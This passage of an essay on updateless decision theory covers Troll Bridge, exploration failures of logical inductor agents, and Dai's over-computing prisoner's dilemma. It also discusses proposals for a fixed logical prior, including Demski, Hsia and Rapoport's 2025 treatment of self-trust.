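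*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that uses such an inductor to choose between the two bills every day, taking the one with the higher conditional expectation. Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's money and bets that taking the $5 will bring 5 and that taking the $10 will bring very little. The agent therefore takes the $5. The trader's bet about the $5 was accurate, and its bet about the $10 is void because the agent didn't take it, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day. The other traders have too little money to move the price. The agent can go on taking the $5 forever and never get evidence that corrects its estimate for the $10.

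This shows that some logical inductors fail, but not that a typical one would. A commenter on the post pointed out that an inductor that also gives probability 1 to everything proved so far would handle this example, because a short proof links each bill to its payment. The difficulty remains when the agent has no such proof and must generalise from past cases.

Exploration cures the example too, since the agent sometimes takes the $10 and the trader's false bets then cost it money. But it creates a new failure in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor knows exactly as much as the agent. Suppose the agent receives the bill it takes, plus $100 multiplied by the probability that its own inductor gives to its taking the $5:

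| Inductor's probability that the agent takes the $5 | Total if it takes the $5 | Total if it takes the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $104 | $109 |
| 0.01 | $6 | $11 |

The inductor can't tell on which days the agent will explore. The prediction is therefore the same whichever bill an exploring agent takes, so taking the $10 always looks $5 better. The agent learns to take it, the prediction shifts to match, and the agent ends up with about $11 a day instead of about $104. In a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it, such an agent learns to defect for the same reason.

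This is awkward for the evidential reading, because a conditioning agent took one box on account of the correlation between its choice and the prediction. An agent whose graph has an arrow from its output to the prediction would take the $5 here, although nobody has a general way to derive that arrow.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes agents with limited computing power that don't need an estimate for every untaken action. They consider hypotheses that recommend actions and promise rewards, test each efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often, and follow those that deliver the promised rewards. They therefore test a hypothesis that recommends the $10. But each test is a real choice that other agents may or may not foresee, so testing alone doesn't show what would happen if the agent chose that way as a rule.

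### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents an argument against the chicken rule and credits all the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10, and staying is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, a troll will blow up the bridge, and the agent will get −10.

In the version for agents that search for proofs, the dumb reason is that the agent's formal system is inconsistent. The agent proves by Löb's theorem that crossing leads to −10, so it doesn't cross. Demski objects to the agent's reasoning. The agent ought to be unsure what would happen, but it is certain that the bridge would blow up, as though crossing could make mathematics inconsistent. He doesn't fault the choice itself, because a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency and so can't prove that the bridge is safe.

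The version for an agent that conditions leads to a bad choice as well. The agent gives probability 1 to whatever it proves. It crosses if it gives crossing probability zero, and stays if it gives staying probability zero. Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher conditional expected utility, and stays if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it gave crossing probability zero. The agent can reason like this:

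1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. Because of the proof, the agent is certain that crossing is worth −10, which is less than 0. It can't have crossed for the expected utility.
4. It must have crossed because it gave crossing probability zero, so the troll blows up the bridge.
5. Therefore, if there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10.
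6. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.

The agent is now certain that crossing is bad, so it stays regardless of its estimate of the risk. It would stay even if the payoff for an explosion were only −0.000001, though crossing would then be the better gamble unless an explosion were more than 99.99999% likely. If the agent had crossed because the odds were good, the troll would not have blown up the bridge.

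Replacing the chicken rule with exploration doesn't help, because exploring is also a dumb reason to cross, and a similar proof still works. Demski reports that an agent using a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops crossing. He calls this a catch-22 because agents need something like the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs, but the rule makes the proof against crossing possible.

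He also calls the puzzle "the real smoking lesion". Crossing indicates a hidden defect, as smoking does, so the agent avoids crossing. This agent goes wrong because it reads its own code, which the robots in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* could not do.

One reader of the post thought the proof-searching agent was quite sane. If it crossed, it would have proved that crossing was a good idea, and so proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski allowed that this might be right for proof search. But he compared the conditioning agent to a chess player who refuses to sacrifice a queen because only bad players do that, and a bad player would bungle the moves that follow. After some discussion, he conceded that the refusal may be reasonable if there is independent evidence that the sacrifice is a bad player's move. He thought it unreasonable if the only reason for calling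 the move bad is that it would reveal a bad player, and he thought the conditioning agent was in that position.

Another reader thought, and Demski agreed, that the agent's conditional beliefs were right for an observer but wrong for the agent. On this view, someone who knows the code and sees the agent start to cross should expect an explosion, but the agent should consider only what crossing would bring about.

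A defender of conditioning might prefer that the agent stop thinking before it finds the proof, or return its beliefs to an earlier state if it has already found it. Demski replied that the proof is short, so an agent that stops early enough to miss it would often act on poor early guesses. He also thought that returning to an earlier state leaves traces of what the agent had learned. Suppose Omega rewards a certain action and punishes all others, but only for agents that have realised this. An agent that realises it and then erases the knowledge goes back to its ordinary business instead of taking the rewarded action, so Omega punishes it.

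The argument doesn't apply to every reading of UDT. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* describes an "easy" way to pass Troll Bridge by using any separate notion of counterfactuals, whether physical or logical. These counterfactuals must be able to contradict what the agent has proved, so that it can accept the proof that it won't cross safely and still suppose that it crosses with its reasoning intact. Troll Bridge is therefore a problem for conditioning and for proof search, and it is the strongest reason among these puzzles to want an alternative to both.

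### When the agent computes too much

An agent that never learns its own output may still learn something else that it would have done better not to know. In a 2009 discussion with Yudkowsky, Dai described two agents who reason in similar ways but are not exact copies. They play a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. An agent that updated on this move would lose the correlation between the two choices, but a UDT agent doesn't update on its input, so it keeps the correlation and can cooperate.

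Then Dai gave the second player enough computing power to calculate the first player's move by simulating it. With the same payoffs as in the game against the program T, a second player that thinks the two moves are 90% likely to match values cooperating at 1.8 and defecting at 1.2. But once it has calculated the first player's move, it defects, because defecting gets it 3 instead of 2 if the first player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the first player defects. The first player expects this and defects too, so each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would get if both cooperated.

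Dai said that whether this happens in UDT depends on what the mathematical intuition module does. If the module is designed to be as accurate as possible, it runs the simulation and destroys the correlation. A less thorough module might get a better result, but the agent doesn't choose how its module works. One participant asked why the second player would provoke mutual defection when it could reason about the other program without running it. Dai replied that the player has no choice if its module runs the simulation. He said that in rock-paper-scissors one would certainly want the module to run it, and he added the case to his list of unsolved problems.

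Proof search has a similar weakness. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game of Slepnev's in which a human and a UDT agent that can simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player is paid their number in dollars. Otherwise neither gets anything. The human reasons that the agent will predict whatever number they write, so they write 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, so it gets $1 and the human gets $9, even though the agent is the better predictor.

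Dai's argument is about correlation, but an agent that uses counterfactuals faces the same case. When it supposes that it cooperates, it must either hold the first player's calculated move fixed or let that move vary with its own choice. If it holds the move fixed, it defects. None of the three readings settles whether a UDT agent should forget the results of its own calculations as well as its inputs.

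*Two Major Obstacles* shows what forgetting them would achieve. An agent has worked out whether a certain sentence is true, while a powerful predictor still thinks it 50% likely. The agent takes either $5 or $10. If the sentence is true, it also gets $100, provided the predictor expects that the agent would have taken the $5 had the sentence been false. An agent that takes the $5 when the sentence is false and the $10 when it is true averages ½ × 5 + ½ × 110 = $57.50. But once the agent knows that the sentence is false, it can't get the $100, so the $10 is better. If it knows that the sentence is true, it can't control what it would have done otherwise, so the $10 is again better. It therefore always takes the $10 and averages $10. Before it worked out the sentence, it would have wanted to commit to the other policy. Poker players face the same problem, since they have to play some bad hands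 like good ones to keep their good hands secret.

### A fixed prior over mathematics

In a 2012 post, *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, Slepnev proposed that agents should refuse to update on mathematical facts as well as on observations. His example was a counterfactual mugging that uses a digit of π instead of a coin. With one commenter's stakes, Omega asks for $1,000 if the millionth digit is even. If it is odd, Omega pays $1,000,000, provided the agent would have paid had the digit been even. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit expects to gain ½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = $499,500 from a policy of paying. If it later sees a proof that the digit is even, paying only loses it $1,000.

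An agent that wants to be the kind it would have chosen to be has to pay even then. Slepnev therefore suggested that UDT should start with a "logical prior", a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that the agent never changes, whatever it proves. He found it startling that such an agent would go on caring about worlds in which 2 + 2 = 5 and accept bargains that help its copies there.

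A fixed prior would solve several problems. If it was set before the agent could work out its own output, every output keeps a positive probability, so conditioning is always defined. If it also predates the proof in Troll Bridge, the agent can weigh the risk and cross. Dai's second player could calculate the first player's move and still choose using prior probabilities that link the two moves. The results would then depend on which probabilities the prior assigns.

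A commenter on Slepnev's post objected that the mugging isn't well defined. If the digit is odd, Omega has to ask what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even, but an agent that really checked would have found it odd. *Doubts about Updatelessness* adds that one mathematical fact has consequences for many others, so Omega would have to change more and more of mathematics to suppose that a digit is different. Omega could change only the most obvious uses of the digit, but then an agent that knew the true digit and Omega's method could adjust its payments to fit the changes.

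These objections apply to any theory that uses a fixed logical prior, whether its agent conditions or intervenes. One forum commenter would avoid them by having agents update on computations but never on observations. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. It would lose muggings that use digits of π, but the commenter expected these to be rare and thought that an agent could bind itself in advance when necessary. *Naturalistic Logical Updates* looks instead for a prior under which the agent would endorse later improvements in its beliefs. It credits Slepnev with the essential idea.

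The problem of the prior was still open in 2025. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write both versions of UDT as conditional expectations. On an observation o, a UDT1 agent takes the action a that maximises

E(u | π*(o) = a),

where u is its utility, the expectation uses its prior, and π* is the agent's own name for its policy. The condition therefore means roughly "I do a on seeing o". For an agent that doesn't already know its policy, they note, this statement is neither a contradiction nor a tautology. They add that UDT avoids causal notions, in keeping with a more evidential view of decision theory.

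This is a clear recent statement of the evidential reading, but it assumes that the agent doesn't know its own output, and that assumption causes the trouble. Demski and colleagues give a reason to find the assumption natural. They study when an agent would trust its later choices enough not to modify itself, and they hold that a realistic agent can't predict those choices in detail. In one of their theorems, the agent knows that its actions will come from the UDT1 rule but not which actions they will be. The theorem also requires the agent to estimate the value of a future choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and they consider the requirement a weakness.

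They then explain why logical induction doesn't yet supply the prior. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything because it has done little computation, so an agent that deferred to them would be following arbitrary judgements. They suggest that the agent should act as though it had updated unless there is a good reason not to. Their example is a counterfactual mugging with a biased coin. Omega asks for $10 if the coin lands heads, and if it lands tails, Omega pays $100 to an agent that would have paid on heads. The agent starts out treating every bias as equally likely and sees some practice tosses before the real one. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have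 seen, the agent should ignore them and pay.

To apply this to mathematics, Demski and colleagues need an equivalent of the practice tosses. Thinking longer changes an agent's beliefs without any input, so they treat its whole state of belief as the observation. But a full description of a logical inductor's beliefs is longer than any statement it has assigned a probability to so far. Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor with extra rules for such long statements. The agent would also need sensible expectations conditional on "in this state of belief, I do a". Demski and colleagues conjecture that further coherence rules would provide these expectations, and describe their ideas as preliminary.
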